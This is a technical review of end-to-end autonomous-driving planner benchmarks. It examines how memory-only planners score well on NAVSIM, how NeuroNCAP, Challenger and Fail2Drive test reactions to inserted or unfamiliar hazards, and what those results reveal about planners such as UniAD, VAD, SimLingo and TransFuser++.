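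1. DrivoR's trained image network converts the camera images of each training scene into 64 vectors, called tokens, that summarise the scene. The researchers store these tokens with the car's position and heading. The complete store for NAVSIM's four cities takes up 6.3 gigabytes.
2. In the test, the planner receives the car's exact position but no images. It retrieves the nearest stored scenes, up to ten within 20 metres and at most one from each earlier drive.
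3. A small network adds information about where each memory was recorded relative to the car, such as 8 metres ahead and facing slightly left. It then compresses the memory from 64 tokens to eight.
4. The planner uses these tokens in place of those from current images. Together with the ego status, they form the basis for 64 possible trajectories, from which the planner selects the one with the highest predicted score.

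Löwens and colleagues trained the planner for five more passes through the NAVSIM data to teach it to use the memories. Most memories come from drives several weeks before or after the test scene. They can show a bend, a crosswalk or how busy a street usually is, but not where the other cars are now.

As a control, the researchers also tested DrivoR with neither images nor memories. All three versions receive the ego status.

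| Test | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM version 1, PDMS | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM version 2, EPDMS | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| RealEngine, one plan per scene, PDMS | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop, PDMS | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop with added road users, PDMS | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |

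On the first version of NAVSIM, DrivoR scores 20.8 points higher with cameras than with ego status alone, and memories recover 18.2 of those points, or 88%. On Bench2Drive, memories recover only 47% of the corresponding difference in driving score. The simpler ego-status network scores 66.4 on NAVSIM's public leaderboard, so DrivoR's design accounts for a few points even without images or memories.

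Most of the gain on NAVSIM comes from knowing the road. With a single memory, the planner reached a PDMS of 89.8. When Löwens and colleagues gave it a detailed map instead of memories, it scored 86.6, more than TransFuser scored with cameras and LiDAR.

MemoryDrivoR has no means of detecting a sofa that fell onto the road this morning, because the sofa would not appear in any memory. Its PDMS is still higher than that of many planners with cameras, so a high NAVSIM score is very weak evidence that a planner can handle an unexpected obstacle.

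Keeping only the NAVSIM scenes with traffic would not solve the problem. In the 5,409 scenes with a vehicle ahead, the camera version scored only 2.7 points higher than the memory version, the largest gap for any type of interaction in version 1. In 135 scenes with merging vehicles, the memory version scored slightly higher.

### How a planner avoids traffic it cannot detect

On NAVSIM, MemoryDrivoR scored 98.3 for avoiding at-fault collisions, close to the camera version's 99.0. This seems to be mainly because each scene begins with the recorded speed and acceleration of a human driver who could see the traffic.

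Suppose the human driver is travelling at 10 m/s and has begun to brake at 2.5 m/s² for a stopped car 25 metres ahead. A planner that continues this braking will stop after four seconds and 20 metres, even if it has not detected the car. Löwens and colleagues examined scenes in which MemoryDrivoR stopped at a red light or before a crosswalk. In most of them, the ego status already showed braking, and the memory of the crosswalk was a reason to keep braking.

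MemoryDrivoR also drives cautiously, especially where traffic is usually dense, and the scoring rewards this. An otherwise perfect plan that makes a tenth less progress loses about 4 of 100 points, while a plan that hits a car loses all of them. NAVSIM also does not count being hit from behind as the planner's fault, so driving more slowly than other drivers expect carries little risk to the score. MemoryDrivoR's largest loss was in progress, where it scored 86.0 to the camera version's 90.0.

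RealEngine, a photorealistic simulator, helps check the role of ego status. On 14 NAVSIM scenes, the memory version matched the camera version when each planner made a single plan from the recorded starting point. In closed loop, the planners replanned repeatedly, so after the first step the car's speed and acceleration resulted from their own earlier plans. The memory version's score then fell by about 15 points, while the camera version's rose slightly. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect if the human driver's braking had been guiding the planner.

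The gap between the two versions widened when the simulator added road users that were not in the recordings. In these 21 tests, the memory version did worse than the version with neither images nor memories, possibly because a planner that can follow the road gets farther and so reaches the added vehicles more often.

On Bench2Drive, every route starts with the car standing still, so the initial ego status gives no hint about what to do. MemoryDrivoR still completed 21 of the 220 routes without a fault. These routes averaged about 110 metres and took 79 seconds, an average speed of 5 km/h. They include all five routes on which a vehicle joins a highway from a ramp. The planner completed these five by slowing down before the ramp, as it had learned to do.

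Making a closed-loop drive long does not ensure that a planner has to observe the traffic. Löwens and colleagues also tested the planners in HUGSIM, another photorealistic simulator, where drives lasted up to 56 seconds. The camera version scored 36.4, the memory version 32.2 and the version with neither 29.1. The differences may be small because the 87 scenarios come from only 12 routes, most of them straight.

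### What the results imply about camera-based planners

MemoryDrivoR's high score reveals a weakness in NAVSIM. It does not show that the ordinary DrivoR ignores traffic, because a planner can use information even when doing so barely raises its score.

The RealEngine results are evidence that DrivoR reacts to traffic. Löwens and colleagues used the same trained planners there as on NAVSIM. With added road users, the camera version scored almost twice as high as the memory version. They trained the planners separately for Bench2Drive, where the camera version completed 11 of 30 routes involving pedestrians and cyclists and the memory version completed one.

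The difference was smaller on the 45 Bench2Drive routes where the car must avoid an obstacle or borrow another lane. The camera version completed eight and the memory version three. Here the difference is small for a different reason: the camera version also fails on most of these routes. A tester should therefore look at the scores as well as the gap between them.

Löwens and colleagues disagree with Poh and colleagues about whether ordinary planners have memorised the test locations. MemoryDrivoR's score doesn't settle this either, because MemoryDrivoR receives its memories and its exact position during the test. An ordinary planner would have to store such information in its weights and recognise the place from its images.

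The most useful way to judge a benchmark result is to compare the planner's score with the best available score from a method that does not see current images. If the two are close, the result is weak evidence of how the planner responds to its surroundings. The memory test requires earlier drives through the same places and fairly accurate positions, so it cannot be used on WOD-E2E, which does not publish positions. A network given only ego status can be tested on almost any benchmark, but it is a weaker comparison because it has no information about the road.

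### Reducing the reliance on ego status

Some developers have changed the planner instead of the benchmark. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, a 2026 conference paper, Tang, Feng and colleagues argue that many planners mix ego status into their image processing too early, which makes it easy to plan from the car's motion and neglect the scene. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has one branch that builds its picture of the surroundings without ego status and another that uses ego status. A further network combines the two branches' proposals into one trajectory.

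Tang and colleagues tested AdaptiveAD by giving it false speeds while leaving the images intact. When the reported speed was zero, its displacement error on nuScenes rose from 0.47 to 4.08 metres, while VAD's rose from 0.61 to 5.54. Both errors grew about ninefold. AdaptiveAD had a much larger advantage at a reported speed of 100 m/s, with an error of 5.06 metres compared with 14.93 for VAD.

With the speed set to zero on NAVSIM, AdaptiveAD lost 25.0 points and VAD lost 29.7. On Bench2Drive, AdaptiveAD's driving score fell 29.6 points and VAD's fell 29.7, but AdaptiveAD started from a higher score, so its relative loss was smaller (60% compared with 67%). Tang and colleagues conclude that their design significantly reduces the reliance on ego status, but their figures support a modest reduction in most conditions and a large one only when the reported speed is wildly unrealistic.

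Giving a planner false speeds also indirectly tests whether it uses its cameras. As with VAD, some of the change in the plan is appropriate, because the right plan depends on the car's speed. Giving both trained planners blank images would be a more direct test. If AdaptiveAD relies more on the scene, its performance should drop more than VAD's.

Tang and colleagues also show a scene in which VAD plans a path into a stopped vehicle and AdaptiveAD plans one around it. This behaviour matters for rare obstacles, but we can't tell from one chosen scene how often either planner would succeed. Measuring that would take many scenes with a stationary vehicle in the lane, and recorded drives contain few of them.

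## Putting a stationary vehicle in the lane

A tester can put a stationary vehicle in the lane by editing recorded drives. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) inserted a vehicle into recorded scenes from nuScenes and let the planner drive. The name comes from Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars with up to five stars and also tests automatic braking and steering.

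No human driver braked for the inserted vehicle, so the planner cannot copy a human's braking as it can on NAVSIM. A planner that only continues the car's motion will hit the inserted vehicle.

### How the test works

Ljungbergh and colleagues chose 14 sequences of about 20 seconds from the nuScenes validation set. For each one they trained a neural renderer, a network that learns the scene from the recorded images and can then show it from new positions and move or remove vehicles. They removed all moving road users and reused one as the target, choosing only from those the cameras had recorded closely enough to render well. They left out pedestrians because the renderer handles only rigid objects.

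In the stationary scenario, the target stands in the ego vehicle's lane, possibly at an odd angle. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and steering, it will hit the target after about four seconds. At 10 m/s, for example, the target is 40 metres away at the start. The planner drives in closed loop, using images from the neural renderer and planning three seconds ahead. A controller and a simple vehicle model carry out its plans.

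The researchers ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the target's position and angle. They scored each run as follows:

$$\mathrm{NNS}=\begin{cases}5 & \text{if there is no collision}\\[2pt] 4\cdot\max\!\left(0,\;1-\dfrac{v_i}{v_r}\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ is what the impact speed would have been if the ego vehicle had done nothing. Suppose the car approaches a stationary van at 10 m/s, brakes late and hits it at 4 m/s. The run scores $4\times(1-0.4)=2.4$. A run scores 0 if the car hits the van at full speed, and 5 if it stops in time or steers around the van.

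Planners that behave very differently can have the same average score. A planner that avoids half of the collisions and does nothing in the other half averages 2.5, as does one that hits the van every time at 3.75 m/s. The collision rate is therefore the clearer figure.

### Detected but not avoided

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two planners from 2023, with and without a post-processing step. This step shifts planned positions away from space that the network predicts other road users will occupy. Of the two planners, only UniAD normally includes it.

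They also tested a simple rule in which the car drives at constant velocity and brakes only if an object is in the corridor ahead. The corridor extends 2 metres to either side and as far ahead as the car travels in two seconds. The rule relies on the objects that UniAD or VAD detects.

| Collision rate | Stationary | Frontal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no post-processing | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
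| VAD, no post-processing | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD, post-processing | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, post-processing | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

Without post-processing, the planners not only hit the stationary vehicle in most runs but hardly slowed down first. UniAD's average score in this scenario was 0.84. The 12.2% of runs without a collision account for 0.61 of that, so the average score of the runs with a collision was

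$$\frac{0.84-0.122\times 5}{0.878}\approx 0.26$$

out of a possible 4. This corresponds to an impact speed only 6.5% lower than if the car had done nothing. The same calculation for VAD gives 7%.

The braking rule used the same networks' detections and avoided the vehicle in more than nine out of ten runs, so the information needed to stop was available, and the planners failed to act on it. Direct measurements support this. UniAD detected the stationary target 97% of the time at 5 to 15 metres and 98% at 15 to 25 metres, and VAD detected it 100% and 96% of the time. A detection counted if it overlapped the target or its centre was within 2 metres of the target's centre. This criterion was lenient, but a planner doesn't need the exact outline of a vehicle to brake for it.

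Post-processing, which also relies on what the network has detected and predicted, prevented most of the stationary collisions but still did much worse than braking. It sometimes left too little room for the car's width, and the car scraped the target. It also adjusted each planned position separately, which in some runs steered the car into the target or made it accelerate just before impact.

Ljungbergh and colleagues attribute the failures to covariate shift, because the planners had learned from ordinary drives without imminent collisions. VAD's training also penalized plans that conflicted with the model's own detections and predictions, but the effect evidently did not carry over to the edited scenes, perhaps because ordinary drives seldom trigger the penalties.

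### Oncoming and crossing vehicles

In the frontal scenario, an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the ego vehicle's lane. Braking can soften this collision but not prevent it, so the ego vehicle has to steer away. In the side scenario, another vehicle crosses at a right angle, and the ego vehicle can either brake or steer slightly to pass it.

The braking rule collided in every run of both scenarios, so unlike in the stationary scenario, a planner that fails has not necessarily missed a simple solution. Poor detection may also contribute. In the side scenario, VAD detected the target only 64% of the time at 15 to 25 metres, partly because it ignores anything more than 15 metres to the left or right.

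The frontal scores still suggest that the planners barely reacted. The braking rule never avoided the oncoming vehicle, but it reduced the impact speed by about 45% and averaged a score of 1.80 with UniAD's detections. UniAD without post-processing scored 0.10, and 0.08 of that came from the few runs without a collision.

NeuroNCAP's overall collision rate gives its three scenarios equal weight, which can hide differences between planners in a single scenario. The braking rule with VAD's detections and UniAD with post-processing both have an overall rate of 68.7%, but UniAD hits the stationary vehicle almost six times as often. To test how a planner handles rare stationary obstacles, a tester should look at the collision rate for the stationary scenario alone.

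### Could the test itself cause the collisions?

Flaws in the rendered images could explain the collisions, so Ljungbergh and colleagues gave the planners both the original and the rendered images of the 14 unedited sequences. With the rendered images, UniAD's displacement error at three seconds rose from 1.16 to 1.24 metres and VAD's from 1.01 to 1.16. On the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1, UniAD stayed at 0.49 and VAD fell from 0.45 to 0.41. These changes are small compared with a collision rate of around 90%.

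Rendering gets worse when the car leaves the recorded path or comes very close to an object, and the unedited sequences test neither case. The planners still detected the target reliably in the edited scenes, but rendering flaws could still disturb a network's planning without disturbing its detection. The measurements do not rule this out, though post-processing succeeded with the same images, which shows that any such effect can be overcome.

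Lack of time is a less plausible explanation. The planners' first plan doesn't have to react to the target, because it covers only three seconds and the collision is four seconds away. But the braking rule applies the brakes only when two seconds remain, and the car still usually stops in time. Stopping from 10 m/s within 20 metres takes a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², far less than an emergency stop.

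All planners share one controller, which may suit some better than others. It could evidently carry out the post-processed plans, since these avoided about two thirds of the stationary collisions. The vehicle model leaves out friction and response delays, which probably makes collisions easier to avoid than in a real car.

A more serious weakness is that the stationary scenario never penalises unnecessary braking. The braking rule's corridor is 4 metres wide, so on a narrow street the rule would also stop for cars parked beside the lane. Its low collision rate is good evidence that the planners had the necessary information, but not that following the rule is good driving. Testing whether a planner can distinguish a blocked lane from a free one also requires scenes with stationary objects beside the path.

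The score doesn't penalise leaving the road either. In *VaViM and VaVAM*, Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues (2025) accidentally produced a faulty planner that left the road and so never reached the target vehicle. This planner scored above 4.0, far better than UniAD or VAD. They recommend also measuring how far the car strays from its intended path and how much progress it makes toward its destination.

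The number of runs makes the results look more precise than they are, because all hundred runs of a scenario take place on the same street with almost the same target position. With only 14 sequences, one or two streets could account for a difference of a few points between two planners, but not for the difference between 6% and 96%.

### Later planners

Bartoccioni and colleagues tested their own planner, VaVAM, which builds on a network trained to predict the next frames of driving videos, including more than 1,700 hours from YouTube. VaVAM uses only a front camera and no post-processing. It hit the stationary vehicle in 41.4% of runs, less than half of UniAD's rate without post-processing but about four times the braking rule's rate. The researchers observed that VaVAM seldom braked hard or stopped completely, even for a bus standing in the middle of the road.

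Larger versions of VaVAM did not collide less often. After training on the same amount of data, the smallest version collided in 50.0% of runs in the frontal scenario and the largest in 56.8%. The smallest version also strayed about 30% farther from the intended path, so it may have avoided some oncoming vehicles by driving imprecisely rather than by reacting to them.

Results for other recent planners conflict. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) and *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) both report tests of SparseDrive from before it was retrained on generated hazards. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) also reports a result for SparseDrive. *Model-Aware Generation* and *PrismAD* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2026) report results for DiffusionDrive.

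| Planner | Tested or listed by | Collisions, stationary | Collisions, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, post-processing | Ljungbergh and colleagues | 34.8% | 68.7% |
| UniAD, post-processing | Bartoccioni and colleagues | 31.2% | 61.1% |
| UniAD | Theocharous and colleagues | 33.1% | 66.7% |
| VaVAM | Bartoccioni and colleagues | 41.4% | 57.9% |
| SparseDrive | *Bridging Past and Future* | not listed | 93.9% |
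| SparseDrive | Theocharous and colleagues | 56.3% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive | Seyam and colleagues | 1% to 7% | 28.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | Ding and colleagues | 32.4% | 51.9% |
| DiffusionDrive | Seyam and colleagues | 6.8% | 37.5% |

Seyam and colleagues report a stationary score of 4.935 for SparseDrive instead of a collision rate. A collision lowers the score by 1 to 5 points, so this score implies a collision rate between 1.3% and 6.5%. According to Theocharous and colleagues, the same planner hits the stationary vehicle in more than half of all runs.

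The three sets of results for UniAD agree fairly well, so the simulator seems to give repeatable results. The conflict more likely comes from how each team set up the newer planners. *Bridging Past and Future* reports SparseDrive's 93.9% without post-processing. *SparseDrive* (2024) describes a built-in step that rescores the planner's candidate paths to avoid collisions, and switching it off could explain a high collision rate. The reason the other two results differ is less clear.

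The navigation command is another possible cause. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) set it to "straight" throughout NeuroNCAP's scenarios so that it would not push the car back toward its route during an evasive manoeuvre. A team that keeps the original commands may get a different result for the same planner.

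Until someone finds the cause, we don't have good enough evidence to say whether recent planners still fail in the stationary scenario or have mastered it. A tester should run the planner with its standard settings and run the braking rule on the planner's detections in the same set-up. If the planner hits the stationary vehicle much more often than the rule does, it is not using information it has. If the rule also collides often, the tester should first check the detections and the set-up.

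Seyam and colleagues also checked whether the planners had detected the vehicles they hit. They counted a vehicle as detected if the planner had found it at least half of the time when it was 5 to 35 metres away. DiffusionDrive had detected the vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions and SparseDrive in 95.8%. With a stricter threshold of 70%, the figures were 89.3% and 92.5%. DiffusionDrive detected crossing vehicles most reliably, yet it collided with them in half of the runs. The diagnosis from 2024 thus seems to hold for these newer planners, although most of their failures in this study involved moving vehicles.

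Over-reliance on ego status does not explain all such failures. BridgeAD, the planner from *Bridging Past and Future*, does not receive ego status, but Ding and colleagues list an overall collision rate of 76.2% for its smaller version.

Planners built on models trained on both images and text have not clearly solved the problem either. Ding and colleagues list a stationary collision rate of 70.0% for Impromptu-VLA and 59.8% for the larger version of Reasoning-VLA. In *Reasoning-VLA* (2025), further training by trial and error on nuScenes clips slightly improved the stationary result but made the overall result worse.

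### Inserted manoeuvres in Challenger

Many sequences in NeuroNCAP had to be designed by hand. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) automates this process for moving vehicles. It picks a random vehicle in a nuScenes scene and searches for a manoeuvre that brings that vehicle close to the ego vehicle, such as cutting in or suddenly changing lanes. It generates many candidate paths, simulates whether the vehicle could drive them, keeps the most threatening ones and varies them over several rounds. A video model then renders the scene for all six cameras.

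Average collision rates rose sharply:

| Planner | Ordinary nuScenes scenes | Challenger scenes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.26% | 7.05% | 27 |
| UniAD | 0.29% | 3.95% | 14 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.099% | 1.671% | 17 |
| SparseDrive | 0.107% | 1.026% | 10 |

Seyam and colleagues cite these results as an increase of up to 26 times. The original table gives 26.1 for VAD, the most extreme of the four results, but this is the increase divided by the old rate, so the new rate is about 27 times the old one. The table also gives rates apparently for ordinary scenes that the same video model had rendered. VAD's rate there is 0.37%, which would reduce the ratio to 19 and suggests that rendering accounts for only a small part of the increase.

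Even the highest rate, 7%, is far below the rates in NeuroNCAP, but the two tests measure different things. Challenger is an open-loop test, whereas in NeuroNCAP the planner drives toward the target until it avoids or hits it.

Challenger also discards any scene in which the ego vehicle could not safely follow the human driver's recorded path. Every remaining scene therefore has a solution, but this filter excludes a vehicle standing across that path, which is NeuroNCAP's stationary scenario. A planner could also avoid every collision by reproducing the recorded path without reacting to the inserted manoeuvre, so a low collision rate on Challenger is weak evidence that a planner responds to hazards. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Xu, Li and colleagues stress that Challenger does not replace real-world testing.

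One advantage of Challenger over NeuroNCAP is that each edited scene has an ordinary counterpart. NeuroNCAP reports no closed-loop runs on the same streets with a familiar hazard in place of the inserted one. Its collision rates therefore measure how often a planner fails, but not how much of the failure is due to unfamiliarity. Measuring that requires having the planner drive familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same route.

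## Changing one thing on an otherwise identical route

A paired test compares two drives along the same road. In one, the planner encounters a situation like those in its training data, such as traffic cones and a warning sign in its lane. In the other, the starting point and the other traffic are the same, but rubbish bins stand where the cones were. If the planner steers around the cones but hits the bins, the road and the traffic can't explain the difference.

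The loss of score from the familiar to the changed routes is the generalisation gap. Researchers usually give it as a share of the familiar score:

$$G=\frac{S_{\text{familiar}}-S_{\text{changed}}}{S_{\text{familiar}}}$$

Here $S$ can be any score. A planner that succeeds on 80% of the familiar routes and 60% of the changed ones has a gap of 25%.

### How Fail2Drive builds its pairs

Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026, was the first CARLA benchmark built on this principle. Its 100 pairs of routes average 219 metres in length and are all in Town13, a simulated area of 100 square kilometres with residential, industrial and rural roads.

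The changed routes belong to 17 new scenario classes in four categories. In the behaviour category, the planner must do something that CARLA's usual training data rarely shows, such as wait in front of a completely blocked road. In the obstacle category, the planner must steer around an unfamiliar object, or a familiar one in an unusual position. In the braking category, it must slow down or stop for something whose appearance has changed, such as a deer instead of a pedestrian. The robustness category adds harmless objects that the planner should ignore.

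Gerstenecker and colleagues extended PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert for CARLA, to check that the changed routes can be solved. The expert succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the changed ones, so nearly all the routes are solvable. The two routes of a pair may still differ in difficulty for a learned planner, because it has to find the solution by itself, while the researchers wrote the expert's new rules knowing what would be on the road.

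Fail2Drive prohibits developers from training on its routes, scenario definitions or new objects. It allows planners built on networks trained on general images and text, although that training data probably included pictures of deer.

### What seven planners lost

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned planners with three random seeds each and averaged the results. Six are end-to-end planners, and the seventh, PlanT 2.0, is a privileged planner.

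| Planner | Input | Success rate, familiar → changed | Harmonic mean, familiar → changed | Gap in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | front camera | 39.1% → 31.4% | 30.3 → 27.5 | 9.1% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% → 27.6% | 41.2 → 33.9 | 17.6% |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% → 46.0% | 52.5 → 48.5 | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% → 56.7% | 72.4 → 61.5 | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | front camera | 79.3% → 55.0% | 80.9 → 62.2 | 23.1% |
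| TransFuser++ | camera, LiDAR | 78.5% → 61.1% | 80.8 → 67.5 | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0% → 58.0% | 86.4 → 64.8 | 25.0% |

The harmonic mean combines the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR) into one figure. SimLingo, which is built on a model trained on images and text, had a driving score of 82.6 on the familiar routes and 71.7 on the changed ones. Its harmonic means are therefore

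$$\frac{2\times 82.6\times 79.3}{82.6+79.3}\approx 80.9\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2\times 71.7\times 55.0}{71.7+55.0}\approx 62.2$$

and its gap is $(80.9-62.2)/80.9\approx 23.1\%$.

The seven planners' average success rate fell from 63% to 48%. In relative terms, their success rate fell by an average of 22.8% and their harmonic mean by 16.3%, while the expert's harmonic mean fell by 1.7%.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two components. A harmonic mean of zero in Fail2Drive therefore means that every run had at least one fault, though the planner may still have reached its destination.

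The success rate is easier to interpret than the driving score. On the familiar routes, TCP had a success rate of 39.1% but a driving score of only 24.7. If every successful route scored 100, the driving score would be at least 39.1, so it must include a penalty that the success rate ignores. The penalty is probably for slow driving, for which CARLA's own protocol multiplies a route's score by 0.70, according to Wang and colleagues. A planner that becomes more cautious on the changed routes could then lose driving score without failing any of them.

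A small gap also doesn't prove that a planner generalises well. TCP and HiP-AD both lost about 20% of their success rate, but that was 14 percentage points for HiP-AD and fewer than 8 for TCP, because TCP already failed most of the familiar routes. Orion has the smallest gap in the table, but it succeeded less often on the familiar routes than PlanT did on the changed ones.

The gap is most informative when planners have similar scores on the familiar routes. SimLingo and TransFuser++ score 80.9 and 80.8 there, so a conventional benchmark would hardly distinguish them, but TransFuser++ is 5 points ahead on the changed routes. It also scores higher on those routes than PlanT, which has the best score of the seven planners on the familiar routes.

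For the separate categories, Gerstenecker and colleagues concentrate on the four strongest planners. Percentage changes can mislead for weaker planners. For example, UniAD's harmonic mean for avoiding obstacles rose by 84% on the changed routes, but only from about 7 to 13. The table below gives the four planners' harmonic means on the changed routes, with the change from the familiar routes in brackets.

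| Planner | New behaviour | Avoiding obstacles | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 70.9 (−5.6%) |
| SimLingo | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) |
| TransFuser++ | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) |
| PlanT 2.0 | 36.7 (−59.7%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) |
| Average change | −53.6% | −33.6% | −7.2% |

### Situations that call for a new behaviour

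In the scenario class FullyBlocked, trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road. The planner should stop and wait until the simulator removes the obstacle after 60 seconds. PlanT's harmonic mean fell by 69.5%, more than any other planner's, although PlanT receives the true position of every object. TransFuser++, the planner that detected a vehicle across the road and drove into it at full speed, had the smallest drop (26.7%) but did not stop reliably either.

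Missed detections cannot explain PlanT's failures, and they do not explain that collision by TransFuser++. A better explanation is that a planner that imitates the expert is trained on many examples of driving around a stationary obstacle and none of waiting in front of one, because stationary obstacles in CARLA's standard scenarios always leave room to pass.

The Wall class replaces the trucks with a large wall. In four out of five cases, the wall shows a life-size photograph of a road. The harmonic mean fell from around 100 to 0 for all four planners. In one example, SimLingo adapted its plan to the photographed road and correctly identified a vehicle in the photograph.

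However, the photograph does not fully explain the failures. A harmonic mean of zero means that the planners also failed in the case without a picture of a road. PlanT receives no images, so no picture could have misled it. TransFuser++ has LiDAR, which measures a flat surface ahead regardless of what is printed on it.

In PedestriansOnRoad, a small group of people walks along the lane in front of the ego vehicle. The planner should follow slowly or overtake safely. SimLingo's harmonic mean fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of runs. It slowed down but came too close and hit the pedestrians when they paused. The text that SimLingo produces alongside its plan often mentioned a car or cyclist that did not exist. This suggests it applied a routine learned for following vehicles, which seldom stop as abruptly as people on foot.

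The average fall of 53.6% in this category overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. In FullyBlocked, Wall and PedestriansOnRoad, the familiar route contains no scenario, so the planner only has to follow the road. Adding even a familiar hazard would probably have lowered the score. In the fourth class, a pedestrian steps out while the ego vehicle is passing a construction site, whereas the familiar route has an ordinary construction site. The changed route is also harder here, because the planner must stop while overtaking.

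A fairer comparison for the blocked road would put a familiar reason to stop, such as a red light or a queue of cars, in the same place. If the planner stops for the queue and drives into the hay bales, it can evidently stop but does not recognise the bales as a reason to stop.

Further training can reduce the failures in this category. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) further trained a version of SimLingo on dangerous situations that its own driving had produced. The resulting planner's success rate across all changed routes was 66%, compared with 55% for the original SimLingo. It succeeded on 80% of the fully blocked routes but only 20% of the routes with a wall.

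### Unfamiliar obstacles and incomplete construction sites

The obstacle category allows a cleaner comparison because the planner has to steer around something on both routes. It is closest to the example of rubbish bins in place of the cones. In the class CustomObstacles, unusual objects block the lane. On the familiar counterpart, a parked car or a construction site blocks it instead, depending on the size of the unusual object.

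On the changed routes, the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate was 11.4 for HiP-AD, 11.7 for PlanT, 11.9 for SimLingo and 22.8 for TransFuser++. With a driving score of around 60, a harmonic mean of 11.9 corresponds to a success rate of just under 7%. The obstacles were large and clearly visible. In one example, the object shows up clearly in the LiDAR points, but TransFuser++ marked no obstacle there.

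Unlike the collision with the blocking vehicle, this failure began with detection. But better detection alone would not have prevented it, since PlanT was given the true positions and did no better. An unfamiliar visual style probably did not cause the failure either, because many of the new objects come from the same source as CARLA's original ones.

The ConstructionPermutations class removes or replaces parts of a standard construction site and so reveals which parts a planner relies on. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the large warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from a harmonic mean of 33.2 to 0. When they removed the cones and left the sign, PlanT fell from 100 to 0. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) had already shown in an open-loop test that PlanT ignored the sign and reacted to the cones. The newer result shows that relying on the cones also causes failures when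 PlanT drives.

Both planners learned from drives by PDM-Lite, but they depend on different parts of the construction site. In the training data, the sign and the cones always appear together, so either one is enough to predict the lane change. A tester cannot tell from the data which one a planner will use, so the tester has to remove each separately.

Gerstenecker and colleagues suspect that TransFuser++ has learned the sign's pattern in the LiDAR data, because SimLingo, which has no LiDAR, fell only from 75.7 to 56.1. This is plausible but not established, as the two planners differ in many other ways. Hiding the sign from the LiDAR while leaving it in the camera image would test the idea directly. TransFuser++ also failed most runs with the complete construction site, so its result could not fall as far as PlanT's.

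In BadParking, the objects are familiar and only their position changes. A parked car partly blocks the lane, as in CARLA's standard scenario, but stands at an unusual angle. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often detected the car but reported the angle they usually saw in training instead of its actual angle. They sometimes still got past, because the right path differed little from the familiar one. So success in this class does not always mean the planner perceived the situation correctly.

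On average, the four planners' scores fell less in this category than in the behaviour category (33.6% compared with 53.6%), but the planners didn't drive any better on the changed routes, where their harmonic means are between 36 and 46 for obstacles and between 31 and 47 for new behaviour. The drop was smaller because they scored lower on the familiar routes to begin with. The published changes imply familiar-route scores of about 56 to 68 in this category, where the planners already had difficulty with ordinary construction sites and parked cars, and 80 to 91 in the behaviour category, where most of the familiar routes are empty.

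### Braking for things that look different

The planners did much better when they had to brake for something whose appearance had changed. They lost only 7.2% on average, and all four kept a harmonic mean above 70. They would not have done this well by memorising the exact look of CARLA's pedestrians, vehicles and signs.

Fail2Drive includes 17 animals that cross the road in place of pedestrians. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ usually reacted correctly to animals with long, visible legs, such as deer and zebras. They more often misclassified or ignored compact animals, such as pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to detect an upright animal as a pedestrian located at the animal's legs. The planners thus generalised partly by an animal's resemblance to a person, which matters less for driving than whether the animal is about to enter the lane.

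Stickers, snow and other alterations to stop signs had no effect on three of the four planners. PlanT's result is little evidence of robustness because the simulator gives it the position of the stop line and no image of the sign. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ have to recognise the sign in their camera images, so their results are evidence that they are robust to this change.

SimLingo's rate of stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% when the signs were altered. It still stopped for them, but farther from the line than usual, and CARLA does not count this as a proper stop. The score alone does not show whether the planner stopped too early or ran the sign, which is a good reason to watch recordings of the failed runs.

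Another class tests which vehicles the planner yields to. In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles take the ego vehicle's right of way at a junction. When an ordinary car did the same, SimLingo and PlanT had noticeably more collisions. They seem to have learned to yield to emergency vehicles rather than to any vehicle about to cross their path. In the remaining classes in this category, a leading car brakes without brake lights or a pedestrian steps out from behind an unfamiliar object.

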